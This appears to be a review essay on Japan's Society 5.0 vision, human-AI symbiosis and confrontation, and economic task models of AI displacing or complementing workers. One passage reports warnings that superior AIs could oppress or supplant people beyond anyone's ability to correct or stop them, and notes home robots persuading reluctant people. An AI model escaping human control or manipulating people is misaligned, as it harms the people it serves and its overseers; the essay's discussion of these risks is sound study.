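# Human-AI Symbiosis or Confrontation in Society 5.0: Concepts, Mechanisms and Social Challenges

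## Society 5.0 and the terms of the debate

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a human-centred society that pursues economic growth and solves social problems together by connecting cyberspace (data, networks, software) with physical space (homes, streets, hospitals and the people in them). The Cabinet adopted the idea in January 2016 as part of a five-year plan for science and technology. AI is central to the vision. AI systems would analyse data from homes, vehicles and clinics, and services and robots would act on the results. Researchers ask what would happen to people in such a society. One possibility is human-AI symbiosis, a lasting relationship in which people and AI systems depend on each other and people benefit. The other is confrontation, in which people compete with AI, or those who own AI compete with those who do not, over work, decisions or control.

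### From hunting society to Society 5.0

The "5.0" refers to a fifth stage of history. Yuko Harayama, an executive member of the government's science council, described the stages in Hitachi's 2017 interview *Society 5.0*. In Society 1.0 people hunted and gathered. In Society 2.0 they farmed, formed larger groups and built nations. Society 3.0 came with the Industrial Revolution and mass production, and Society 4.0 is the information society, which adds value by linking intangible assets through networks. Society 5.0 builds on the information society. The scheme is crude as history, since farming and manufacturing continued after computers arrived, but Harayama's point was about priorities. "Digitalization is a means," Harayama said, "but we humans must remain central actors." Technology had driven social development until then, and the planners wanted to start instead from the kind of society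 that makes people happy.

Most writers quote the definition on the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page, which describes a "human-centered society" that uses "a highly integrated system of cyberspace and physical space" to grow its economy and solve its social problems at the same time. The Cabinet Office credits this sentence to the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan of 2016, although a footnote in its annual strategy for 2023 credits it to the plan "and other documents". The passage that introduces the term in the Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) instead describes a "super smart society" that supplies goods and services to the people who need them, when and in the amount they need, so that everyone can live a vigorous and comfortable life whatever their age, gender, region or language. "Society 5.0" at first named the series of initiatives that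 would lead to this society.

The plan's drafters were also reacting to other countries. Germany had its "Industry 4.0" programme, the United States an Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and China "Made in China 2025", and all three applied information technology mainly to factories. The Government of Japan proposed to use the same technology in transport, health care, finance and public services as well. It expected people to "coexist" with robots and AI, which would tailor services to each user. It also expected companies to integrate their personnel, accounting and legal departments with the new systems, so the vision included office work from the beginning.

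### The problems behind the vision

The Government of Japan named a low birth rate, an ageing population, the decline of rural economies and communities, and limits on energy, resources and food among the country's most pressing problems. Ageing also raises the cost of social security, which the planners saw as a major constraint on living standards. About 27.3% of Japan's 127 million people were 65 or older in 2016, and The Japan Times (2018) gave an official projection of 38.4% by 2065. Harayama added that the labour force was shrinking, which would make weak labour productivity a more serious problem. The Japan Economic Foundation presents Society 5.0 as a growth strategy that could also support exports, since Japan could share the solutions it finds with the many countries that will age later.

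This background gives the Japanese debate an unusual starting point. Where employers cannot fill their vacancies, a machine may take over a worker's task without putting anyone out of work. But a national labour shortage can coexist with a surplus in particular occupations. A shortage of carers in a mountain village does not help an accounts clerk in Osaka whose employer buys software to do the clerk's work.

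The government restated the vision, then five years old, in the 6th Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in March 2021. The plan described Society 5.0 as a society that is sustainable, resilient against threats and unpredictable situations, safe and secure for its people, and able to let each person achieve well-being in their own way. *Development of Science, Technology, and Innovation Policies* (2024), from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), attributes the restatement to sharper international competition over AI and quantum technology, more evident climate change, and COVID-19, which had sped up these changes. It also reports that the government's review of its own policies found Japan had failed to make full use of the information technology on which Society 5.0 depends.

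### How the loop works

The 6th plan specified digital twins as the mechanism for joining cyberspace and physical space. A digital twin is a computer model of a real thing, such as a person, a bridge or a town, kept up to date with new measurements. In MEXT's description, planners build a detailed twin from many kinds of data, use AI with the twin to change something in the physical world, then reproduce the result in cyberspace and repeat the cycle. A thermostat runs a very small version of this loop when it measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off as needed, and measures again. Society 5.0 would use far more varied data, and its AI would predict likely events as well as react to past ones.

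Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone in a small town. The loop begins with sensing. A wristband records her pulse and sleep, a motion sensor registers how often she gets up, and her clinic provides her prescriptions and blood pressure. The Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Fields of Healthcare and Caregiving* lists similar inputs: real-time physiological data, records from health-care sites, and information on infections and the environment.

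In the analysis step, software adds the new readings to the woman's twin and uses it to simulate her future health. Hirosaki University has designed a similar health-care twin, which combines molecular, physiological, lifestyle and social data to simulate a person's future health and produce personal recommendations. For the woman, the software might find that she walks a little less each week, project a higher risk of a fall by winter, and estimate how much a weekly exercise class would reduce that risk.

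The last step is action in the physical world. Her phone, a nurse or a robot in her home prompts her to go to the class. The Cabinet Office envisages robots that help with daily living and provide conversation, so that people can live comfortably on their own. It also envisages robots that lighten the burden on care staff. If the woman walks more, the sensors record it and the twin's forecast changes.

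Someone or something has to decide how to act on the analysis. The Cabinet Office wants citizens to "play a central role in decision-making", but its account of the loop doesn't specify where that role belongs. A nurse might approve every recommendation, see only the alarms, or learn of a message after the software has sent it. All three arrangements fit the official description, but they leave very different amounts of judgement to the nurse and the woman.

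The 6th plan goes far beyond one household and envisages a digital twin for every element of society. The Government of Japan was more cautious in 2016. It wrote that a framework to link all kinds of systems at once was not realistic, and prioritized eleven systems, including transport and energy.

### Industry 5.0

Society 5.0 is often discussed alongside Industry 5.0, the European Commission's vision of a sustainable, human-centric and resilient industry. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare the two in *Industry 5.0 and Society 5.0* because their coexistence has caused confusion. Both put people at the centre, and since 2021 both have stressed sustainability and resilience. But Industry 5.0 is about European industry, so it is concerned primarily with people as workers. Society 5.0 is meant to balance economic advance with the solution of social problems across Japanese society, so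 it also covers people outside the workforce, such as a retired woman of 82. Research on assembly-line robots can therefore bear on both visions, while research on nursing-home robots belongs more naturally to Society 5.0.

### What became of the idea

The Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025* (2025) was still an implementation plan for the 6th plan, and so for Society 5.0. The 7th plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026 and which runs from fiscal 2026 to 2030, has other priorities. In the Japanese text, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), the term "Society 5.0" occurs once in 72 pages. It appears in a subordinate clause on page 10, where the Cabinet sets its aims for the country with the earlier Society 5.0 "in mind" and in light of the changes of the past five years. The Cabinet then describes a society with a "strong economy" and includes national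 security in the definition.

The plan has six pillars: the revival of basic science; a concentration on strategic technologies; the linking of science with national security; ties between industry, universities and government; science diplomacy; and reform of how the government runs the system. No earlier basic plan included the link with national security, according to *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), a news article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The government aims to invest 60 trillion yen in research and development over the five years, and 180 trillion yen together with the private sector.

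Officials have dropped the slogan elsewhere too. In a statement reproduced in the Prime Minister's Office's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented the plan as a strategy for growth and security and did not mention Society 5.0. MEXT's *Outline of 2026 White Paper on Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026) does not mention it either. The Japanese white paper itself (MEXT, 2026) reviews what each past plan stressed and mentions Society 5.0 under the fifth. An OECD analyst wrote in the policy database entry *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) that the 6th plan emphasised Society 5.0 as a social vision, while the 7th gives more weight to research capability, growth and economic security.

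The ideas behind Society 5.0 have lasted better than the name. The Cabinet Office's text opens its survey of the country with population decline, ageing and a structural labour shortage, and warns that thinly populated areas may struggle to maintain even minimum public services. It keeps the aim of well-being for each person. The passage on smart cities still includes digital twins and the goal of a "human-centred society", and the Cabinet wants 180 local areas to run smart-city services that can exchange data by 2030, up from 80 in 2025. The Cabinet also counts changes in the structure of employment among the social risks of new technology. AI policy now has a separate document, the AI Basic Plan of July 2026. Writers who still frame their work around Society 5.0 are therefore using a vision to which its sponsor now gives less prominence, although the problems that prompted it have, by the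 Cabinet's account, become more acute.

### Tasks, automation and augmentation

Much of the disagreement about AI and work comes from using a few words loosely, and a single job can show how they differ. A care worker in a nursing home checks on residents at night, lifts and bathes them, writes up their records, talks with them and their families, and decides when to call a doctor. Each of these is a task, a unit of work within a job, which a person, a machine or both can do.

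Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. A care home automates its night rounds if it fits bed sensors that detect breathing and movement, and carers stop making the rounds. Augmentation is the use of AI to make a person more productive at a task they still do. Software augments a carer's record-keeping if it drafts the care record from the carer's spoken notes, and the carer corrects and signs it.

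Economists also classify machines by how they affect the demand for workers. A machine is a substitute for carers if a fall in its price reduces demand for them, and a complement if it increases that demand. Substitution is not the same as automation, nor is complementarity the same as augmentation.

Suppose a care home needs eight carers each night, and each spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on rounds. Sensors that take over the rounds free sixteen hours, the equivalent of two carers. The manager could cut two posts, keep all eight carers and give the hours to conversation and exercise, or hire more if the lower cost per resident lets the home open another wing. If the home had only been able to recruit six carers, the sensors would fill the gap and nobody would lose a job. The same automation can therefore reduce, maintain or increase the number of carers employed. The effect of augmentation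 on jobs is just as uncertain. Carers who write records in half the time can look after more residents each, so a home with a fixed number of residents might need fewer carers.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

The choice between symbiosis and confrontation therefore involves two questions, one about work and one about judgement. The question about work is when AI lowers the demand for people's labour, when it raises it, and who gets the gains. The question about judgement is when a person with AI decides better than either would alone, who has the authority to decide, and whether people keep the ability to judge for themselves. People can fare well on one and badly on the other. The nursing home could keep all eight carers but reduce them to carrying out whatever the software recommends, or it could cut two posts and leave the remaining six carers with full control over every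 decision.

No single kind of evidence settles either question. Concept papers can define a good relationship between people and AI, but they don't show that anyone has achieved it. Economic models show which conditions lead to displacement and which to higher demand, but not which conditions hold. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of AI, though usually on narrow tasks and over short periods. Employment and pay records cover whole economies, where the effect of AI is hard to separate from interest rates, demography and other changes happening at the same time. Studies of single workplaces can follow a change from the purchase of a machine to the new rota, but their findings may not apply elsewhere. Surveys record what people say they do, hope and fear, which is poor evidence of how AI has changed their jobs. Policy documents are reliable evidence of what a government intends,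 but Japan's own review of Society 5.0 shows how far practice can lag behind.

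## What symbiosis and confrontation mean in the concept papers

Writers on computing borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology more than half a century before Society 5.0. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. Licklider, an American psychologist, hoped that people and computers would form partnerships this close, but wrote that none existed yet.

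### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two existing arrangements. Most machines extended a person's arm or eye, while the person supplied all the initiative and direction. In some large control systems, the designers had aimed for full automation but fallen short, and the operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". For example, a night carer whose only job was answering a bed sensor's false alarms would be part of such a system.

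Licklider's case for symbiosis drew on a small study. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his own working hours as a technical worker. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Comparing six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise took several hours of calculation, because no two experimenters had defined their measure in the same way. Once the figures were comparable, he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. Licklider admitted that a sample of one is poor evidence, but the finding suggested how to divide work between people and computers.

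In Licklider's account, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a clearly secondary role. It would have to respond quickly enough for people to use it while thinking through a problem. To show the trouble with slow computing, Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets 47 seconds of computation next week, after the battle is over.

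Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

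Chess has already gone through this sequence. In the years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a person with a computer could still beat the best computer alone. Computers now vastly outperform any person or human-AI team, according to Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) in *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society*. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas in a nursing home somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

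### From confrontation to symbiosis

*From Human-AI Confrontation to Human-AI Symbiosis in Society 5.0* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the best-known paper to pair the two terms for Society 5.0, presents confrontation as the starting point and symbiosis as the goal. Its subtitle refers to the "challenges" and "mechanisms" of the transformation. The article appeared in *IT Professional*, a magazine published by IEEE. IEEE's *Call for Papers* had invited work for the magazine's May/June 2022 special issue on a Society 5.0 that would be "Human-Centric, Decentralized, and Hyperautomated". It is unclear whether a society can be both human-centric and hyperautomated.

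The order matters because it implies a forecast. If confrontation comes first, it may be a transitional problem that managers and governments can work through. In Licklider's sequence, partnership comes first and may end when the machine can do the work without a human partner. Both could happen in banking. One bank might cut staff when it buys new software and later redesign the remaining jobs around it, to the employees' benefit. Another bank's analysts might work happily with the software for five years, until it can do the analysis without them. A researcher who studied either bank in a single year could easily mistake a temporary stage for the final outcome.

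### A human-centred society full of machines

Gladden (2019), in *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0?*, sees an "apparent paradox" in the Japanese government's aim to make society more human-centred while surrounding people with robots and AI systems that learn, decide and act with increasing autonomy. Some of these systems may exceed the abilities of the people they serve. Gladden therefore asks the more basic question of whether such a society would be more or less human-centred than earlier ones.

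Gladden argues that societies have always had non-human members. The study sorts the expected human and non-human members of Society 5.0 into six categories and finds an earlier analogue for each. Pets and working animals, for example, have long taken part in society without being citizens, and Gladden expects robots to have a similarly limited role.

The historical comparison makes Society 5.0 less strange, but I doubt it resolves the paradox.

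Gladden's criterion for membership in society is so broad that it includes Sherlock Holmes and Godzilla, because they influence what people buy, make and talk about. Meeting this criterion therefore cannot show whether people still run their society. An AI system, unlike a sheepdog, might decide which patients a nurse should see first.

*Center of Advanced Research for Human-AI Symbiosis Society (HASS)* (2025), by the founders of that Keio University center, objects instead to the vision's focus on society. It argues that society is only a concept that emerges from what individuals do, and that too much attention to it obscures the people. It proposes "Humanity 2.0" as the next step after Society 5.0.

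### The mixed-life society

Researchers at the Hitachi Kyoto University Laboratory took nearly the opposite approach and started from the group. In *Social Co-OS*, Kato, Kudo and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can build a complete digital twin of a society, because what observers notice depends on the theories they already hold, so they cannot turn everything into data, and because people do not always act rationally on the data they have. A government that used such a twin to optimise a whole society would therefore optimise the wrong thing. Kato and colleagues instead propose a "mixed-life society", in which people entrust themselves to one another through digital systems. In *Generative AI trial for nonviolent communication mediation*, Kato (2023) describes the aim as freedom combined with solidarity among people who hold different values.

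The proposed system has two loops. The slow loop handles politics. In the laboratory's example, a community has to choose how to produce and use its own energy. A simulation generates about 20,000 options and scores each for its effect on the local economy, its use of natural energy and its cost to households. Residents repeatedly choose between two of these values, and software infers how much weight each resident gives to each of the three. A facilitator then uses a map of these preferences to look for a compromise that nobody objects to strongly enough to reject.

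The fast loop handles administration. Sensors record how people behave at home, software estimates their personalities, and the system chooses a prompt that should get them to cooperate, for example by saving electricity. If behaviour or circumstances change, the community can return to the slow loop and revise its agreement.

The evidence for the personality estimates is weak. Kato and colleagues report correlations between 47 measures of household behaviour and five personality traits. The strongest is 0.49, between neuroticism and the movement of a small desk. The strongest correlations for extraversion, openness and agreeableness range from 0.28 to 0.37 in absolute value, and conscientiousness has no significant correlation in the results they show. With 235 pairs to test at the usual 5% threshold, about twelve would look significant by chance even if none of the measures were related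 to personality.

Kato and colleagues acknowledge the risks of paternalism and lost privacy. They answer that people would join freely, with informed consent, and that individuals and groups would still make the final decisions. But they suggest that the software might eventually infer a group's intentions without asking its members, and could show a selfish participant's neighbours how far that person departs from the shared goals. Under those conditions, someone who joined freely might still find it hard to refuse a compromise.

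The laboratory later extended the idea to AI. Hitachi's *"We" Society of Humans and AI* records its January 2024 symposium, where the Kyoto University philosopher Yasuo Deguchi proposed a relationship in which neither people nor AI control the other. Deguchi started from the observation that nobody can do anything entirely alone. Even a cyclist depends on the bicycle and on the people who invented, built and sold it, so the one who acts is a "We". A good "We" keeps its centre empty, whereas in a bad one, such as a dictatorship, a few members occupy the centre and take the benefits. Another speaker, Hitachi's Tadayuki Matsumura, wanted AI to express its own opinions and disagree with people, which implies that a symbiotic relationship needs some confrontation, at least in argument.

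### Roles at work and views of intelligence

The mixed-life society concerns whole communities. Tan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Workplace Artificial Intelligence Role Classification*, start from the individual employee and distinguish four roles that AI can play:

- An opponent takes over some of the employee's work, usually repetitive and structured tasks.
- An assistant is subordinate to the employee and helps with structured, basic tasks, as a digital personal assistant does.
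- A colleague works alongside the employee and extends the employee's skills on complex tasks. Tools for data analysis and prediction are the main example.
- A leader allocates work, supervises it and evaluates it, as the algorithms of delivery platforms do.

These roles describe relationships, so one program can have several of them. Software that drafts care records is an assistant to the carer who dictates them and an opponent to the clerk who used to type them. If a manager uses its timestamps to rank the carers, it also becomes part of their leadership. The classification also depends on how employees see the AI. Tan and colleagues cite research in which employees felt less secure after their firms introduced customer-service chatbots, especially human-like ones, and studies linking the fear of replacement to hiding knowledge from co-workers and sabotaging service. Employees can therefore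 treat AI as an opponent, with consequences for the firm, before it has replaced anyone.

Peeters and colleagues describe three views in the debate. People with a technology-centred view expect AI to surpass human intelligence and to solve even the problems it causes. They think human involvement would then add bias and delay, and they see the main danger as superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people in every area. People with a human-centred view believe that AI lacks essential human qualities such as empathy and moral reasoning. They want it to support people under human control, and they fear designs that neglect people's social nature. People with a collective view believe that intelligence lies in groups of people and machines, and they look for harm that emerges from the system as a whole. Researchers at VU Amsterdam pursue a related programme called "hybrid intelligence".

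Supporters of the human-centred view have two arguments for keeping people in control. The practical argument is that AI is narrow and brittle, so people must compensate for its failures. The moral argument is that some decisions, such as whether to kill, should never belong to a machine, however well it performs. Peeters and colleagues list among the tenets of this view that AI will remain relatively limited for the foreseeable future. Progress since 2020 has undermined that prediction, so the case for human control now depends more on the moral argument.

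Despite its slogan, Society 5.0 does not fit neatly under the human-centred heading. A writer in Asia Times points out that the intelligence in the Japanese vision lies mostly in the circulation of information around the loop and less in any one machine, which is close to the collective view.

### Three senses of confrontation

"Confrontation" refers to at least three different conflicts in this literature. The most familiar is competition for jobs. Hitachi's research website describes machines replacing people in routine mid-skill work, while demand grows for creative specialists and for workers in jobs that are harder to automate, such as cleaning and waste sorting.

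People can also keep their jobs but lose authority over decisions. *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026), a paper on education, relays the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that earlier technologies extended human abilities but left judgement to people, whereas generative AI both produces claims to knowledge and assesses them. Teachers could lose control over assessing their own students this way, partly through a software developer's default settings. Flouris, Patkos and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Reliable Human-Machine Symbiotic Collaboration*, a report from a joint European and Japanese workshop, expect home robots to need negotiation and persuasion skills, for instance to get a reluctant person to take medicine. Researchers on a project reported by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, use the phrase "instability of autonomy" for what happens when AI robots take part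 in decisions.

Loss of human control is more extreme, because no user, owner or government can correct or stop the system. Deguchi told the symposium that AIs with personhood and superior intellect might oppress or supplant people, and compared preventing this to raising a child who will not abuse its parents once it is stronger than they are. Deguchi advised that if developers cannot create the conditions for that, society should restrain them from building such AIs.

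Delivery platforms show that one of these conflicts can occur without the others. A platform may create work for thousands of riders, so there is no shortage of jobs. The company can change or switch off its algorithm whenever it likes, so people have not lost control of it. Yet riders may have almost no influence over how the algorithm sets their fares and assigns their trips. Peeters and colleagues discuss Uber and Deliveroo as cases in which one group of people can use AI to control another, and they do not blame the technology itself.

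### How far the biological metaphor goes

In biology, symbiosis in its broad sense includes both mutualism, in which both species gain, and parasitism, in which one gains at the other's expense. The definition Licklider quoted, of two dissimilar organisms living together in close association, also fits a tapeworm and its host. The idea of mutual benefit came from the example he chose, the fig tree and the fig wasp.

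Anyone who calls a relationship between people and AI symbiotic, and means that it is good, has to show the benefit separately, because dependence alone doesn't establish it. Flouris and colleagues want a symbiosis that "avoids symptoms of parasitism", and they worry about weaker memory and attention, unjustified trust in critical situations and a gradual loss of problem-solving ability. These are concerns rather than findings, but they show why a short trial could mislead. For example, a robot that reminds an 82-year-old woman to take her medicine may improve her health this month, but if she gradually stops keeping track of it herself, she could be worse off if the robot breaks.

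A fig wasp gains food and offspring from its partnership, but it is much less clear what record-drafting software gains when a nursing home installs it. The vendor gains revenue, but it is not one of the partners in the metaphor. Deguchi argues that people should not treat even today's AIs as slaves, although human benefits should take priority over theirs. An AI's interests would count equally only if it had personhood, which for Deguchi requires the ability to choose between right and wrong and a fear of its own death, or at least behaviour that expresses such a fear. Gladden, by contrast, does not expect artificial members of society to merit recognition as moral subjects in the foreseeable future. If AI systems have no interests, strict mutualism between people and AI is impossible, and the useful question is how the gains are divided between the systems' owners and the people who use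 or work under them.

Symbiosis can be read as only a design goal. Licklider used the word this way, for a partnership that engineers might one day build. This reading avoids the problem about AI's interests, because designers can aim for mutual dependence that leaves people better off without settling whether the machine benefits. But designing for symbiosis does not show that it has been achieved, and writers easily slip from stating the goal to treating it as achieved. Flouris and colleagues ask for research to bring about a beneficial symbiosis, yet they also write of "Entering the Age of Human-Machine Symbiosis", as though it had begun.

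### Claims that data could test

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether an AI deserves consideration or whether a machine may ever decide to kill, and no experiment will settle it. Much of the rest becomes a disagreement about facts once proponents of each framing have to state what result would count against it.

| Framing | Claim to test | Result that would count against it |
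|---|---|---|
| Licklider's partnership | A person with a computer does better than either alone, and the person spends more time on goals and judgement | The computer does as well alone, or the person spends the day on checks and exceptions |
| The passage from confrontation to symbiosis in Zhang and colleagues | Workplaces that start with conflict over AI later produce gains for employees as well as owners | The conflict persists, or successful partnerships end in replacement |
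| Gladden's paradox | People keep effective authority as autonomous systems multiply | People with the right to override a system rarely do so, even when it is wrong |
| The mixed-life society of Kato and colleagues | Communities that use both loops reach agreements that minorities freely accept | Minorities give way under pressure, or leave |
| The four roles of Tan and colleagues | Employees react differently to the same software when its role changes | Reactions depend on pay and job security, whatever the role |
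| Technology-centred view | Removing people from a decision improves the result | People catch serious errors that the AI misses |
| Human-centred view | Human control improves results in unfamiliar or morally sensitive cases | Human intervention makes those results no better, or worse |
| Collective view | Better interaction between people and AI improves results more than better AI does | Most of the improvement comes from better AI, however people work with it |

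## Economic models of when AI displaces workers and when it complements them

Competition for jobs is the easiest conflict between people and AI to express as an economic model. Such a model can also show which facts would settle a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

### The task model

Many recent models build on the work of the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes production as a list of tasks. To sell a shirt, a firm has to design it, spin and weave the fibre, dye the cloth, keep the accounts and find customers. Either labour or capital can do each task, and capital includes software as well as machines.

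An older approach relates output to the amounts of labour and capital, without modelling tasks. It treats every new technology as making either labour or capital more productive at everything it does. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this misdescribes automation, because a welding robot moves welding from people to machines rather than making welders better at it.

The model arranges tasks along a line, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks from the start of the line to a point called I, and people do the rest, up to the end, called N. Automation moves I towards N, which leaves people with fewer tasks. New tasks that suit people move N further out, and the oldest tasks drop off at the other end, so the line stays the same length. In the simplest version of the model, each task receives the same fixed share of spending. If the line has length 1, labour's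 share of income is N − I, the length of the section done by people.

An identity connects the tasks to pay:

wage bill = value added × labour's share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour. It equals value added multiplied by labour's share of it, where value added is the value of what employers produce minus what they buy from other firms. Automation lowers labour's share because machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). It also lowers production costs, so output grows and employers need more labour for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks for people raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect) and also raise output.

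Automation on its own therefore always lowers labour's share of value added, but it can raise or lower the wage bill, depending on how much better the machine is than the worker. Replacing low-paid workers with software that is only slightly cheaper displaces just as many of them but adds little output to offset the loss, so a mediocre call-centre chatbot can harm workers more than an excellent one.

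The wage bill combines pay and employment, so a 7% fall could mean 7% fewer jobs, 7% lower pay for everyone, or some of each. In the model, the split depends on conditions in the labour market. The wage bill also changes when spending moves between industries that use more or less labour, and when firms shift between labour-intensive and machine-intensive tasks because wages have changed relative to the cost of capital.

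In the model, new tasks do not necessarily keep up with automation. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they did in the United States between 1947 and 1987, when a reinstatement effect of equal size offset displacement and the wage bill per head grew by 2.5% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement then accelerated and reinstatement weakened. They infer both effects from the part of each industry's change in labour share that changes in wages and capital costs cannot explain. Other causes, such as weaker trade unions, could contribute to that part, although Acemoglu and Restrepo find that it is correlated with separate measures of automation and new tasks.

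### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal weight, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. If output is 100, the wage bill is 60. AI then takes over ten of the people's tasks, and labour's share of output falls to 50%. If output stayed the same, the wage bill would fall to 50. But production is now cheaper, and output rises by 12% to 112. Labour receives half of this, 56, so the wage bill is about 7% lower than before.

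With labour receiving half of output, output would have to rise by 20%, to 120, to keep the wage bill at its original 60. New tasks could also close the gap. If five new tasks for people replace five that machines did, labour's share rises to 55%. Even with output still at 112, the wage bill would be 61.6, about 3% higher than at the start.

The 12% rise in output is a high estimate. The ten tasks account for about a tenth of all costs, so if AI halves their cost, the direct saving is only about 5%. A larger rise requires other changes, such as new investment or software that also speeds up the remaining workers.

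The break-even point rises as people's share of tasks shrinks. If people did only 20 of the 100 tasks and AI took ten of them, output would have to double to keep the wage bill constant. An economy that has already automated most of its work therefore needs faster growth, or more new tasks for people, to keep the wage bill from falling when AI takes over more tasks.

### Five kinds of technology

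A worker's pay depends on which tasks AI takes, but the arithmetic treats all tasks as equally valuable. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) extend the model to cover the value of workers' knowledge. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They sort technologies into five kinds, with examples mostly from the electrician's trade.

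| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on labour's share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Roughly none | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Roughly none | Ambiguous |
| Automating: moves tasks from workers to machines | A robot that installs cable | Lowers it | No |
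| Task-creating: produces new tasks that need new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Raises it | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A device that reads blood oxygen without a blood sample | Either way | Ambiguous |

Acemoglu and colleagues call only task creation unambiguously pro-worker, reasoning that expertise earns a high wage when it is needed and scarce. In the United States, for example, school crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days or less, while a controller needs years of training.

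The same reasoning explains the other cases. A faster cable stripper lets an electrician complete more installations, but electricians earn less if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises. A cable-laying robot makes their knowledge of cabling nearly worthless, even if demand for cabling rises sharply. The oxygen reader lets a medical technician do what used to require someone to draw blood, a laboratory to test it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the people who used to do the work may lose. Fibre-optic networks, by contrast, needed expertise that had not existed before, so the electricians who acquired it did not undercut anyone.

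Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs an untrained person through each repair. Airlines might hire more people, but they would stop paying for a mechanic's training. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose rare faults and handles their paperwork. It extends their expertise, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the trainees don't take anyone's job. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases are rare.

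New jobs count as new tasks in this sense only if they need new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because the skills were common or quick to learn. New expert work may also go to people other than those who lost the old work. After 1980, automation in the United States displaced many factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education.

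### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of pro-worker technology is paradoxical, because it requires a technology both to widen what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads an ability makes it less scarce. Gans points out that education has the same effect. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Literacy lost most of its premium once schools taught everyone, yet nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers.

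Demand for an ability can grow faster than its supply, so the paradox is not a strict contradiction. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of data scientists, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000.

Gans's point about prediction is harder to answer, as the example of an AI teaching aid shows. Acemoglu and colleagues count the aid as pro-worker because it might help teachers do more sophisticated work, which might lead schools to want more teachers. But the same aid might instead let people with less training teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Nobody can tell from the software alone which will happen, because that depends on how many people enter teaching and how much more teaching schools want to buy.

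It is also unclear which workers' interests should count when judging whether a technology is pro-worker. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues think ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own a taxi licence. They do not call the apps pro-worker, but a policymaker who gave each driver's interests equal weight might, because the new drivers vastly outnumber the old ones.

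Gans would start instead from a market failure. Economists recognised fossil fuels as a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution, and a case for steering AI should likewise identify what its price leaves out. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss such failures and propose nine policy directions, but Gans finds it hard to connect the proposals to any particular failure. The five kinds work well for describing what a technology has already done to a trade, but they are much less reliable for deciding which tools a government should fund.

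### When a firm stops short of full automation

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to help experts more often than it replaces them, partly because a tool has to be almost flawless to work alone but can sometimes err and still be useful as an adviser to an expert. If that is right, whether AI replaces experts depends largely on how much it costs to make a good system nearly flawless.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model whether AI displaces or complements workers as a firm's decision about a single task. The firm can use people alone, build an AI system accurate enough to match them, or build a less accurate system and pay people to finish the work. It chooses the option with the lowest total cost, which is the pay of the people it still needs plus the cost of the AI, including engineers, training data, and computing power to train and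 run the system.

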